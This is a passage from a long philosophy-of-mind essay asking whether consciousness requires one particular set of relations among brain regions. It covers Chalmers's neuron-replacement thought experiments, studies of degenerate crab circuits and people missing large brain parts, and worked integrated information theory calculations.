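Their evidence is that neuroscientists successfully compare brains across individuals and species. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a famous map of the cortex in 1909, studied 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas he thought corresponded. But *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to their argument, objects that testing Putnam's premise requires similar traits that evolved separately, not structures inherited from a common ancestor. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, add that studying one realisation can be informative even if there are others. For example, someone who didn't know the rules of chess could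 guess from the eight identical pieces in the front row that they all move alike, even though people can also play chess with coconuts. The success of brain mapping therefore doesn't show that minds have only one physical basis.

It's also unclear what "the same grain" means. A psychologist can narrow the subject from vision to colour vision to a particular type of colour vision, but *What is “the grain problem”?*, a post on the Brains blog, questions whether brains have a matching series of levels.

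The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro use a stricter test for multiple realisation that doesn't depend only on grain. Two systems must perform the same function in relevantly different ways, and the differences must contribute to that function. Two corkscrews of different colours fail, because colour has nothing to do with pulling corks. In their 2016 book, Polger and Shapiro accept that camera-like eyes and compound eyes pass. In their view, the ferrets that saw with rewired auditory cortex fail, because they saw less well than normal ferrets. They conclude that multiple realisation exists but is much less common than functionalists have assumed.

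These criticisms give little support to the necessity claim. Having any experience at all is about as coarse as mental properties get, so Bechtel and Mundale would advise looking for an equally coarse property of brains. The necessity claim instead ties it to one exact set of relations among brain regions. Matching the grain might support the claim that one particular experience, described in full detail, needs one detailed organisation.

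### Fading qualia

Chalmers wanted to know what happens to experience if the brain's material changes and its organisation doesn't. He uses the word *qualia* for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. His *fading-qualia argument* starts by assuming the opposite of what he believes, that a silicon system with exactly his organisation would feel nothing. He then imagines turning himself into that system:

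1. A surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to the same electrical and chemical signals with the same outputs.
2. The surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can now exchange digital signals, without any chemistry between them.
3. The surgeon continues until chips have replaced every neuron, along with any other cells whose activity matters to the organisation.

Each replacement does exactly what the old part did, so the person behaves normally throughout. By assumption, the person has rich experiences at the start and none at the end, so the experiences must either vanish suddenly or fade.

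If conscious experiences vanish suddenly, replacing a single neuron could remove a whole field of experience, and swapping the neuron back would restore it. Chalmers finds this very implausible because it would require a kind of sudden break found in no known fundamental law.

If experiences fade as brain parts are replaced, one of the intermediate systems, which Chalmers calls Joe, has only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe says the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he sees tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears a distant rumble, and the headache he calls throbbing is barely a twinge. Joe means what he says. He forms the same judgements as the original person because the processes behind them work as before. He is conscious, rational and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences.

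Joe's functioning stays the same, unlike that of people falling asleep, whose thinking and behaviour change as their experiences fade. Chalmers thinks it is much more plausible that Joe's experiences never faded, in which case the all-silicon system is conscious too.

John Searle suggested another possibility, in which the patient realises he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could produce these new beliefs, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did. Unless beliefs can change independently of everything that happens in the system, a thought as different as "I'm going blind" requires some difference in how the system works.

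### Dancing qualia

The fading argument leaves open whether the silicon system would see blue where the original person saw red, because a gradual shift from red to blue needn't make anyone wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences are. Chalmers's *dancing-qualia argument* is meant to rule out this possibility as well.

Suppose the original person sees red and the silicon system sees blue. Between them is a series of systems with 10 percent of the brain replaced, then 20 percent, and so on. Ten unnoticeable changes can't lead from red to blue, so at least one neighbouring pair must have noticeably different experiences, although they differ in only a tenth of their parts. Now suppose the first system in that pair also has the silicon version of that tenth as a backup, with a switch between the two circuits.

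When someone flips the switch, the experience should change, perhaps from red to blue. But the rest of the brain receives the same signals from either circuit, so the person doesn't pause, look surprised or think that anything has happened, even if the colours alternate while the person stares at an apple. Chalmers considers this even less plausible than Joe's predicament, because the person misses a large change while paying full attention, whereas Joe is wrong about a faint experience. Chalmers concludes that the two circuits must produce the same experience.

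Chalmers admits that his argument can't exclude very small differences in experience, since ten unnoticeable steps could lead from dark red to a slightly darker red. He also admits that it doesn't directly cover systems that run at different speeds, because a much faster circuit wouldn't work in a normal brain. He doubts that experience depends on speed alone, but the swap can't rule this out.

### What the replacements would establish

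If both arguments succeed, they establish the *principle of organisational invariance*: any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious system, and in the corresponding state, has the same kind of experience. The states must correspond because a sleeping twin might otherwise count as having the same organisation as someone awake. Chalmers offers the principle as a law of nature, not a logical truth.

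Organisational invariance is the principle that every system with the same fine-grained organisation as a given brain has the same experience as that brain. The necessity claim requires the converse, that every system with that experience, or with any experience at all, has that organisation. Chalmers's arguments can't show this, because they change the brain's material while keeping the relations among its parts fixed. A test of the necessity claim has to change those relations.

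If a surgeon changed the relations and the patient's experience faded, the patient might well notice and say so. The argument couldn't then rely on the implausibility of someone being wrong about their own experience. But the dancing-qualia argument can be adapted to count against the necessity claim. Suppose a device has the same inputs and outputs as a small brain region but different relations among its parts. Switching between the region and the device would change nothing in the rest of the brain, so the person would notice no difference. If people notice large changes in their experience, then the switch doesn't cause one, and the exact relations inside the region were not necessary.

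This adapted argument weakens as the device replaces more of the brain. Chalmers's claim that there is no room for new beliefs depends on every part doing what its predecessor did. If one device replaced all the regions involved in forming judgements, its inner workings might be too different from theirs for anyone to assume that it judged anything.

Organisational invariance doesn't guarantee that silicon can be conscious. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if only systems made of neurons, glia and the like could be conscious, because the laws of nature might prevent other materials from having the required organisation.

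### Replacing a shared region

Neural reuse makes it harder to check whether a replacement part is truly equivalent. In Anderson's survey, the average large region of cortex was active in about nine of eleven task domains. If surgeons replaced such a region and tested the patient only on language, they might declare the device equivalent after the patient did well, even if the patient would fail in all eight of the other domains.

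A tiny circuit shows how this could happen. The original fires only when two sources signal together, but the substitute fires when either one does. If the sources are always both active or both silent in language tasks, the two circuits behave identically there, and the surgeons have compared them on only two of the four possible combinations of signals. In a musical task, one source might be active alone, and then the substitute fires when the original would not.

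The device therefore isn't a functional equivalent, and organisational invariance doesn't apply to it. An equivalent part has to respond correctly to every pattern of signals the original could receive, in every state the original could be in. If a region performs one fixed operation in all its tasks, as Anderson thinks, copying that operation is enough for all nine domains, but if its contribution changes with its surroundings, as Pessoa thinks, the substitute has to change in the same way.

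A patient with the faulty device might still be conscious, because someone who can no longer do sums or follow a tune still has experiences. Failing the test shows that a substitution has changed the brain's organisation, but not whether the change affects consciousness.

### Could there be such a part, and would anyone notice?

Cao doubts that an artificial neuron could do everything a living one does, as the replacement argument requires, and other critics suspect that what neurons do is impossible to compute. Chalmers replies that if silicon can't duplicate a neuron's function, then no silicon system has the brain's organisation, and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. This reply protects the principle but removes the example that made it interesting. His arguments still need some pair of materials that could gradually replace each other. He thinks such pairs surely exist, and that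 it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for them.

Another objection is that people's judgements about their experience could fail to match it. Some patients with brain damage insist that they can see although they are blind. Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that a healthy mind always notices large changes. In his post *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) argues that introspection could miss a real difference in experience in the dancing case, so the scenario isn't absurd. A commenter defends Chalmers by noting that he called the scenario very strange, but never a contradiction. Dietrich (1998) goes further and argues that the gap in the dancing-qualia argument cannot be closed.

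The subject would report no change whether or not the experience changed, so the report can't favour either answer. Chalmers says there would be no point in performing the experiment, since everyone knows what the subject would say, but he also thinks the report would be evidence for his view that would be hard to dispute. The argument has to rest instead on what people already know about noticing changes. In ordinary life, a change in experience comes with a change in how the brain works, so ordinary cases can't show what would happen if the brain's organisation stayed the same.

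Chalmers has a good reply, based on the fact that the molecules in a person's neurons change constantly while the neurons keep doing their jobs. If a change of material could alter experience without anyone noticing, people's experiences might be changing all the time. A critic could say that swapping one molecule for another like it matters less than swapping a neuron for a chip, but would then have to explain why. The replacement arguments make organisational invariance more plausible than its rivals but don't prove it, and Chalmers claims no more than that.

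### Matching states, transitions and responses to intervention

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, propose a more exact account of when two systems have the same organisation, a relation they call *intrinsic causal-computational realization* (ICCR). They had earlier defined functional states by inputs and outputs alone, which made a giant table of answers equivalent to a brain that gave the same answers. ICCR also requires the two systems to match internally.

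Take a brain B and a machine M. Pair each relevant state s of the brain with a state of the machine, and do the same for each input u and each intervention a, such as stimulating or disabling a part. If h stands for all these pairings, and Δ gives the next state, then ICCR requires

> h(Δ_B(s, a, u)) = Δ_M(h(s), h(a), h(u)).

The brain and the machine must end up in matching states if they start in matching states and undergo matching inputs and interventions. Measurements of their internal parts must also match. The states must be real causal differences within each system, not labels an observer has attached. If consciousness depends on the body or the environment, the machine needs counterparts of those too.

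Kanai and Ma illustrate the idea with a system so simple that nobody would call it conscious. It has two internal parts, x and y, each either 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if exactly one of the input and the old value of x is 1. Otherwise, y becomes 0. The output is x. The table compares this system with three substitutes, starting with x and y both at 0. In the last column, someone sets y to 0 after the first step.

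| System | Outputs for inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 | Outputs for inputs 1, 1, 0, 0 | Outputs for inputs 1, 0, 0, 0 after setting y to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Recording of the first run | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | No y to set |
| Lookup table | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | No y to set |
| Computer with a register for each part | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

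The recording fails as soon as the input changes, because nothing in it responds to new events. A recording of a brain would fail for the same reason, however detailed it was. A file containing a connectome fails even before the input changes, because it has no activity at all.

The lookup table stores the right output for every possible series of inputs. Four inputs require only 16 entries, but a hundred would require more than 10³⁰. Even a complete table has no part that plays the role of y, so nobody can change y and watch the effects spread. Kanai and Ma would accept a table only if its physical organisation matched the original's inner workings, which would make it much more than a list of answers.

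A digital computer can pass by matching this small system if one of its registers stores x, another stores y, and they really change each other according to the rule. Kanai and Ma leave open whether a computer running a brain emulation would pass, because the answer depends on which states of the hardware and software count as the system's own. Under integrated information theory, these are states of the hardware and the answer is no, but Kanai and Ma think that combinations of hardware elements might also count. They acknowledge that they have no rule for choosing the right grain.

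Gidon and colleagues describe a case that poses a problem for any view of this kind. They simulated five connected neurons that all fired in response to green light, recorded the activity, and played it back into the same neurons. Their playback device compared each neuron's voltage with the recording and injected current only to correct a difference. When they showed the green light again during playback, the voltages already matched the recording, so the device injected no current and the neurons behaved exactly as they would have without it. But if the light had been red, the device would have forced the neurons to repeat their response to green.

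If the device counts as part of the system, the system responds differently from the original when its input changes, so it fails ICCR. Its experience could then differ because of a device that had no effect on what the neurons did. In reply to a similar puzzle, Kanai and Ma say that idle machinery isn't part of a system's intrinsic organisation. That would let them ignore the playback device, but they would then have to describe how the neurons would respond to red light if the device weren't there. It's hard to see what in the neurons' actual situation justifies this.

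If these problems can be solved and consciousness depends only on the organisation that ICCR compares, two systems that match in that organisation have the same conscious properties. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. They also allow for approximate matches by assuming that a small difference in organisation makes only a small difference to experience. How small the difference in organisation has to be is unknown, and the assumption could fail if consciousness switches on at a sharp threshold.

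None of this makes a match necessary, because two systems that don't match could both be conscious. Kanai and Ma use a function to map each organisation to its conscious properties, and a function can give the same output for different inputs, as squaring gives 9 for both 3 and −3.

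## Different wiring with the same capacities

*Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (Edelman and Gally, 2001) defines degeneracy as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. In the genetic code, for example, several different codons (three-letter stretches of DNA) specify the same amino acid. Edelman and Gally argue that degeneracy occurs throughout biology, from genes to whole populations. If consciousness is also degenerate in this sense, different relations among brain regions can produce it, and the necessity claim is false.

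### Degeneracy, redundancy and reuse

Degeneracy is easy to confuse with *redundancy*, in which identical parts do the same job. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, an article about the immune system, explains the difference with boats. A boat with two engines is redundant because either engine can replace the other, while a boat with sails and oars is degenerate because it can move by two different means.

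A brain can show redundancy, degeneracy and reuse together, because the first two concern how many parts can do one task, while reuse concerns how many tasks one part can do. A boat, for example, can have a spare oar (redundancy), a sail as well as oars (degeneracy), and oars that the crew use both to row and to push off from the bank (reuse). Zerilli's duplicate circuits would be redundant. *Multistability and metastability* points out that different combinations of muscles can produce the same movement, which is degeneracy.

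Degenerate parts usually share only some of their abilities, as the article *Degeneracy* explains. Sails and oars both move a boat, but only the oars work in still air. An animal that lacks one of two degenerate circuits may therefore seem normal until it meets a situation that only the missing circuit could handle.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

The stomatogastric ganglion is a small cluster of neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Hardly anyone thinks it has experiences, but it is useful for studying degeneracy because researchers know its wiring and can easily measure its output. Part of that output is the *pyloric rhythm*, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. A pacemaker fires first and inhibits the other two groups. As the inhibition wears off, the LP neuron rebounds and fires, followed by the PY neurons.

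Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely a circuit's parts must be set to produce this rhythm. Their computer model had one neuron for each group and seven inhibitory synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of the LP neuron and six of the PY neuron, which differed in the ion channels in their membranes. Four synapses could have any of five strengths, and three could have any of six. The weakest setting was no connection at all, and the strongest almost fixed the receiving cell's voltage. The number of possible circuits was therefore

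> (5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 150 × 135,000 = 20,250,000.

They simulated every one, which took several months, and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. They compared 15 features, such as cycle length and the gaps between bursts.

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features within the lobsters' normal range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

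Differences among the neurons can't account for all these successes. Each set of synapse strengths appeared with only 150 sets of neurons, so the 452,516 successful circuits must include at least 3,017 different sets of strengths. Among the successful circuits, the strengths of six of the seven synapses ranged from zero to the maximum, so some circuits lacked connections that others had. Prinz and colleagues also looked for circuits that were nearly indistinguishable. They chose a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and, for each, collected the circuits that differed from it by less than 10% on every feature. The three groups contained 534, 633 and 207 circuits, and most synapses still varied over the whole range.

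But nearly 98% of the circuits failed, and in the successful ones the synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron was almost always weak or absent. The pacemaker inhibits each of the other neurons through a fast synapse and a slow one. In successful circuits, the LP neuron tended to receive strong fast inhibition and weak slow inhibition, which lets it recover sooner, while the PY neuron tended to receive strong slow inhibition. The rhythm therefore depends more on the synapses' relative strengths than on their exact values. A defender of the necessity claim might hope to find roughly the same thing in conscious brains.

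The connections were not enough to produce the rhythm either. With the same synapse strengths, some combinations of neurons burst in the right order, while others burst irregularly or included silent cells. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes a later test of 100 versions of the circuit with similar rhythms but different settings. The researchers randomly changed either the connections between cells or the channels inside them, and every version was more sensitive to changes inside its cells. Those changes involved 27 settings, compared with only seven for the connections, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a map of the connections would have left out much of what kept these circuits working.

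Real circuits may vary less than the model allowed. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine whether animals build circuits from such different settings. The model also left out two types of neuron, and Prinz and colleagues acknowledge that fewer circuits might pass if they also had to work in the presence of the chemicals that modify the rhythm in living animals. Measurements from crabs still show substantial variation. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* (Marder, 2023) reports that any given property of the circuit differed between animals by a factor of two to six. This is much less than the hundredfold range of some synapses in the model, but it means the circuits are far from identical across animals.

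This variation makes averaging a risky way to look for a species-typical web. Marder describes a set of 2,000 model neurons, of which 164 fired a single spike in each burst. A neuron built from the average settings of those 164 fired three spikes per burst, unlike any of them. The same thing can happen on the see-saw, where a child of 30 kilograms at 2 metres and a child of 40 kilograms at 1.5 metres each balanced the plank. A child of their average weight at their average distance, 35 kilograms at 1.75 metres, gives a product of 61.25 instead of 60 and tips it. Similarly, averaging many conscious people's brains might produce a web that would not work in anyone.

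### Differences that appear under stress

A defender can object that these circuits match only under the conditions in which researchers compared them. Temperature is a good way to test this, because it affects every channel and synapse, and a crab can't keep its body warm. Biologists describe the effect with a number called Q₁₀, the factor by which a process speeds up when the temperature rises by 10°C. Suppose two processes run at the same rate at 7°C, one with a Q₁₀ of 2 and the other with a Q₁₀ of 3. At 23°C, their rates have increased by factors of

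> 2^(16/10) ≈ 3.0 and 3^(16/10) ≈ 5.8.

One process now runs almost twice as fast as the other, so a circuit that relied on their balance could fail.

Marder reports that the circuits of virtually all the crabs keep their rhythm from 7°C to 23°C. The rhythm gets faster, but the bursts keep their order and relative timing. Above that range the animals differ. Rinberg, Taylor and Marder (2013), in *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, isolated the pacemaker and heated it to 31°C. In some preparations it sped up, in others it slowed down, and in many it stopped. Marder thinks the animals fail in different ways because their circuits have different settings. A crab's history matters too. Preparations from four different years all looked normal at 11°C, but by 31°C those from 2006 and 2016 had lost all activity, while those from 2012 and 2021, when the ocean was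 warmer, still had a robust rhythm.

These results help the defender in two ways. First, real circuits can match in ordinary conditions and differ under stress, much as the surgeons' faulty device differed from the original only outside language tasks. Second, extra requirements rule out many solutions. According to Marder, random searches rarely find settings that keep a circuit working as it warms.

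However, Alonso and Marder (2020), in *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, produced several different models that keep the rhythm over a range of temperatures. Real crabs' circuits also behave alike over nearly the whole temperature range the animals meet in the sea, which Rinberg and colleagues give as 8°C to 24°C in a day. They diverge mainly in conditions that crabs seldom have to survive. The defender would need to argue that a conscious system must respond as a human brain does even to extreme stress, but people differ in how they respond to heat, and nobody doubts that they are all conscious.

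### Brains with large parts missing

A stomach rhythm can show that different wiring produces the same capacity, but not that consciousness is such a capacity. Human brains with missing parts are more direct evidence. Coppola (2023) uses these cases in *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* to ask which of the brain's major divisions are necessary for experience. He considers the cortex, the cerebellum and the *subcortex*, which includes the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the brainstem.

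The cerebellum, at the back of the head under the cortex, contains most of the brain's neurons. A few people are born without one. They have slight to pronounced difficulties, but as far as anyone can assess, they still have experiences. Yet brain scans repeatedly show differences in the cerebellum between conscious and unconscious people, and magnetic stimulation of it can affect how people perceive movement and emotion. A brain region can therefore reliably correlate with consciousness, and even influence what someone experiences, without being necessary for experience.

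Coppola also describes an eight-year-old child with almost no frontal lobes. The child had trouble with attention and abstract thought but fairly normal emotions, language and memory. Doctors judged the child from speech and expressive behaviour, much as people judge one another. Few people would conclude that the child felt nothing.

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire brain hemisphere, usually to stop severe epilepsy in a child. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, studied a middle-aged man who had the operation as an adult, after a large stroke. Six years later, they scanned him at rest and compared him with 20 healthy people. In his remaining hemisphere, all seven networks they examined had stronger functional connectivity with one another than in the comparison group. They call him high-functioning, assume he is conscious, and ask how the brain supports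 consciousness with one hemisphere gone.

If sameness requires a one-to-one mapping between regions, his brain can't match a typical one, because the regions of the lost hemisphere have no counterparts. A defender could group each region with the matching one on the other side, so that his remaining hemisphere contained nearly every part, but his functional connectivity would still be different. People also normally use both sides for many tasks. For example, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, note that understanding other people reliably activates matching areas in both hemispheres. They studied people with only one intact hemisphere because activity on both sides doesn't show that both are needed.

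This one man's case refutes the claim that consciousness requires the usual relations among all the regions of both hemispheres. It doesn't show that his experience is the same as before the stroke. It also doesn't show that just any half of a brain would be enough for consciousness, since the operation left the structures beneath the remaining hemisphere in place.

### Children with almost no cortex

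In *hydranencephaly*, a child is born with most of the cortex missing. Doctors commonly expect such children to remain in a vegetative state, awake at times but unaware of anything. Coppola describes four children, reported by Shewmon and colleagues in 1999, whose neurologists had predicted this with complete certainty. The children had small remnants of cortex and caregivers who had bonded with them. They played with toys, preferred certain music, became anxious around strangers and responded differently to different people.

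Coppola also cites a survey of more than 100 caregivers, of whom 91% said the child recognised family members. Someone who loves a child may see recognition in a chance smile, so this answer is hard to interpret. But 91% also said the child didn't locate the source of bodily pain, which suggests they weren't giving the most hopeful answer to every question.

Another difficulty is that the children's remaining cortex might produce whatever experience they have. Coppola replies that this tissue is highly abnormal and may not work at all. He also reports on a three-year-old girl whose scans showed no cortex. She recognised her mother's voice, laughed, cried and played, and one clinician who saw her said that she "definitely felt emotions". This testimony is useful, but it came to Coppola through personal communication rather than a controlled test.

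Doctors who deny that such patients are conscious sometimes assume what they need to prove. One 32-year-old woman with hydranencephaly made facial expressions of joy when she heard music, and her behaviour resembled that of minimally conscious patients. The author who reported her case nevertheless diagnosed a vegetative state, reasoning that there can be no consciousness without cerebral hemispheres. Because the diagnosis assumed that principle, her case can't count as evidence for it. Shewmon and colleagues add that a hopeless prognosis can be self-fulfilling, because a child whom nobody expects to respond may get little chance to learn.

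Smiling and turning towards a voice might be automatic, so they don't establish that these children are conscious. Coppola accepts that nobody can prove or disprove it. He argues that clinicians infer consciousness from behaviour in other patients and should apply the same standard here. This is a good argument against dismissing the children's responses, but it shows at most that they are likely to be conscious.

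To test whether the subcortex takes over the cortex's work when a brain develops without a cortex, Coppola turns to animals whose cortex researchers removed. Rats without a cortex still mated, groomed and played much as other rats do, although they hoarded less and were worse at skilled movements. Rats and cats that lost the cortex as adults had deficits surprisingly similar to those of animals that lost it soon after birth, so unusual development can't explain all the abilities that remained. The evidence from monkeys is much weaker. In 1914 Karplus and Kreidl described seven monkeys that survived for more than a day. Only one recovered substantially, and the researchers sometimes found remaining pieces of cortex afterwards. Coppola draws no strong conclusion about primates.

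### What the survivors share

Damage to the subcortex has more drastic effects. Injuries confined to certain parts of the brainstem can cause coma, and Coppola concludes that only damage to the brain's evolutionarily oldest regions seems to eliminate experience altogether. He tentatively proposes that the subcortex, together with the body and its surroundings, is enough for basic feelings such as pain and hunger, while the cortex and cerebellum make more complex experience possible.

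This proposal gives the defender a much better version of the claim, in which consciousness may require only the relations among the brainstem and other deep structures, while the rest of the web can vary. The people without a cerebellum, the man with one hemisphere and the children with hydranencephaly all have these structures. But Coppola points out that many scientists regard the brainstem as a background condition, which switches on processes elsewhere without producing experience itself, just as a television needs a power cable but the cable doesn't produce the picture. The hydranencephalic children count against this interpretation only to the extent that they are conscious and their remaining cortex is idle.

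Degeneracy also limits what we can infer from cases where only one part is missing. A boat can still travel if it loses its sails or its oars, but not if it loses both. Likewise, some people seem to be conscious without a cerebellum and others with very little cortex, but it doesn't follow that someone who lacked both would be conscious. Consciousness might require at least one of them, even if it doesn't require either one in particular.

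The reverse mistake is also possible, because removing one part can cause a loss that removing another part repairs. Damage to the visual cortex impairs sight. In the *Sprague effect*, further damage to the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, restores some of it. Coppola credits the neuroscientist Björn Merker with suggesting that this illustrates how the cortex and subcortex depend on each other. One explanation is that losing the cortex leaves the midbrain under too much inhibition, which the further damage relieves. A researcher who made only the first change would wrongly conclude that this kind of sight requires the visual cortex, because, as with the see-saw, reaching another working arrangement takes two changes.

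Timing makes a similar difference. People born without a cerebellum sometimes manage fairly well, while a 38-year-old had hallucinations and uncontrollable emotional outbursts after surgeons removed a tumour from the cerebellum. Coppola's explanation is that a mature brain has calibrated itself around all its parts, whereas a brain that never had a part adapts to its absence as it develops. Such interdependence can be severe, but it reflects the relations that a particular brain has come to rely on through its history, and other brains can come to rely on different ones.

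### Birds, octopuses and less familiar candidates

Differences in wiring are larger between species. Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, and many of their neurons that do comparable work are in clusters instead. In 2020 Andreas Nieder and colleagues reported that neurons in crows tracked the birds' reports of a faint stimulus. Because an animal sometimes reports a faint stimulus and sometimes misses it, researchers can separate neural activity that goes with the report from activity that goes only with the stimulus.

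In a person, activity like this could reasonably be considered a possible correlate of conscious sight. But a crow's report is a trained response, and the neurons might reflect its decision to respond without reflecting any experience. If crows are conscious, then consciousness doesn't require a layered cortex. It might still depend on deeper structures that vertebrates share, since birds also have a brainstem and a thalamus.

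Octopuses could be a counterexample to the claim that consciousness requires a specific set of relations among brain regions. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and its central brain is laid out very differently from any vertebrate's. A defender of the claim who accepted that octopuses feel pain would have to describe the required relations broadly enough to cover both kinds of nervous system. That description might include little more than signals from the body, some way of combining them and some influence on action, and many machines could meet it.

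Nicolas Rouleau and Michael Levin go much further in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*. They begin with cognition, which they think many kinds of system can achieve. Brains of very different shapes support learning and decision-making. Simple ganglia, lab-grown neurons and organisms without neurons show some of the same abilities. Slime moulds, for example, learn to ignore a repeated stimulus, and pea plants respond to risk. Rouleau and Levin object that scientists call a change "learning" in an animal but mere "adaptation" in a single cell, even when the measurements look the same.

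Rouleau and Levin then extend the argument to sentience. Nobody can observe another creature's experience directly, so we can attribute sentience only from behaviour or from brain activity that accompanies people's reports. They want researchers to apply that standard equally to all systems, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. They also think it highly unlikely that every sentient being in the universe uses the neural circuits found in humans.

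The argument that cognition is multiply realizable is strong, at least for simple kinds of learning. It is weaker for sentience because, as Rouleau and Levin accept, a system could in principle produce the same functional results without sentience. If so, a slime mould's learning shows that learning doesn't require a brain, but leaves open whether the slime mould feels anything. Applying the same behavioural test to everyone doesn't solve this problem, because a test that is too generous for slime moulds doesn't become reliable when researchers use it more widely. Rouleau and Levin's point about the universe is more persuasive, but it is a judgement of probability, not an observed case.

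The evidence against the necessity claim gets less certain as the wiring gets less familiar. The man with one hemisphere is plainly conscious, but what remains of his brain is ordinary human brain. An octopus has a radically different nervous system, but we can only infer that it is conscious from its behavior. Human cases are enough to show that consciousness doesn't require every major region and its usual connections. Showing that it also doesn't require some set of relations among deeper structures, common to all conscious animals, would take better evidence that an animal without those structures has experiences.

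## Theories on which relations themselves make up experience

Studies of unusual brains can show that consciousness survives without a particular relation among brain regions, but they cannot explain why any relation matters. Two theories offer an explanation by treating experience itself as a structure of relations. *Integrated information theory* (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, identifies an experience with the pattern of causes and effects inside a physical system. *Neurophenomenal structuralism* explains what an experience is like by its similarities to and differences from other experiences.

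### From axioms to causes and effects

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts with the features that, according to its proponents, every experience must have, and works out what a physical system would need in order to match them. Most other theories of consciousness start with the brain and look for the processes that produce experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) sets out the version that most of the current debate concerns. It begins with the fact that experience exists and adds five *axioms*, each with a physical counterpart.

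| Axiom | What it means for an experience | What a physical system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for whoever has it | Its parts affect one another, not just the outside world |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | Its present state picks out one past state and one future state |
| Integration | It is one whole, not several experiences | Every way of dividing it disrupts its causes and effects |
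| Exclusion | It has definite borders | It is more integrated than any other set of parts that overlaps it |
| Composition | It has structure, such as a body on a bed in a room | Its parts have causes and effects in combination as well as alone |

The relations in the last column are causal. A researcher would find them by putting the system into each possible state and recording how likely each next state is. IIT uses no other information about the system, such as what it is made of.

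The step from the second column to the third is what Albantakis and colleagues call an inference to a good explanation, not a proof. In *Integrated information theory*, a largely sympathetic review, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) concede that exclusion isn't obvious from introspection. In *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the evolutionary neuroscientist Mallatt (2021) worries that the theory's long chain of reasoning was checked against evidence at few points, so one wrong step could have misdirected all the later ones.

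The last step of the argument also has a gap. Albantakis and colleagues hold that a system that meets these requirements needs nothing more to be conscious, because no other feature is essential to every experience. But a system could have all the features that experiences share and still lack whatever makes something an experience, just as a tax form, like every novel, has words in a definite order but is not a novel.

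### Two units that affect each other

Suppose units A and B can each be 0 or 1, and at every step each takes the other's old value. If A is 1 and B is 0, the next state is certain to be A at 0 and B at 1. To measure how integrated the pair is, replace the signals between the units with coin tosses and see how much less likely that next state becomes. If its probability is p before this cut and q after it, the loss is

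> φ = p × log₂(p/q).

Cutting both links leaves both values to chance, so q is 1/4 and the loss is 2. Cutting one link makes q 1/2 and the loss 1. IIT uses the cut that causes the smallest loss relative to the number of connections it could affect. Here the two cuts tie at 1 per connection, and IIT breaks ties by taking the larger total loss, so the pair's *system integrated information*, φₛ, is 2. The same calculation for the previous state also gives 2. If the two results had differed, IIT would have used the smaller one.

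Without the link from B to A, B still copies A, but A takes a random value at every step. A division that cuts only links from B to A now changes nothing, so p equals q and the loss is zero. IIT judges a system's integration by its weakest division, so φₛ is zero for the one-way pair, however strong the link from A to B.

| Pair | φₛ |
|---|---|
| Each unit always copies the other | 2 |
| Each unit copies the other correctly 90% of the time | 1.37 |
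| Each unit copies the other correctly 75% of the time | 0.66 |
| B always copies A, but A ignores B | 0 |

A set of parts with a higher φₛ than any set that overlaps it is a *complex*, and only a complex has an experience. A *distinction* is what a part, or combination of parts, specifies about the system's past and future, and *relations* are the overlaps among distinctions. The strengths of the distinctions and relations add up to Φ, the quantity of consciousness.

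McQueen, Durham and Müller (2023) calculate Φ for the two-way pair in *Quantum Superpositions of Conscious States in a Minimal Integrated Information Model*. If A is 1, then B must have been 1 and will be 1 next. If B is 0, then A must have been 0 and will be 0 next. These two distinctions each have a strength of 1, as do the two relations, which each connect the past and future sides of a distinction, so Φ is 4. Earlier versions of IIT gave the same pair a Φ of 2 and then 1, so the value means little outside the version used to calculate it. *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) adds a requirement that a system have a range of alternative states. A perfectly predictable pair may not meet it, so the two-way pair's Φ may change again, but the one-way pair's would still be zero.

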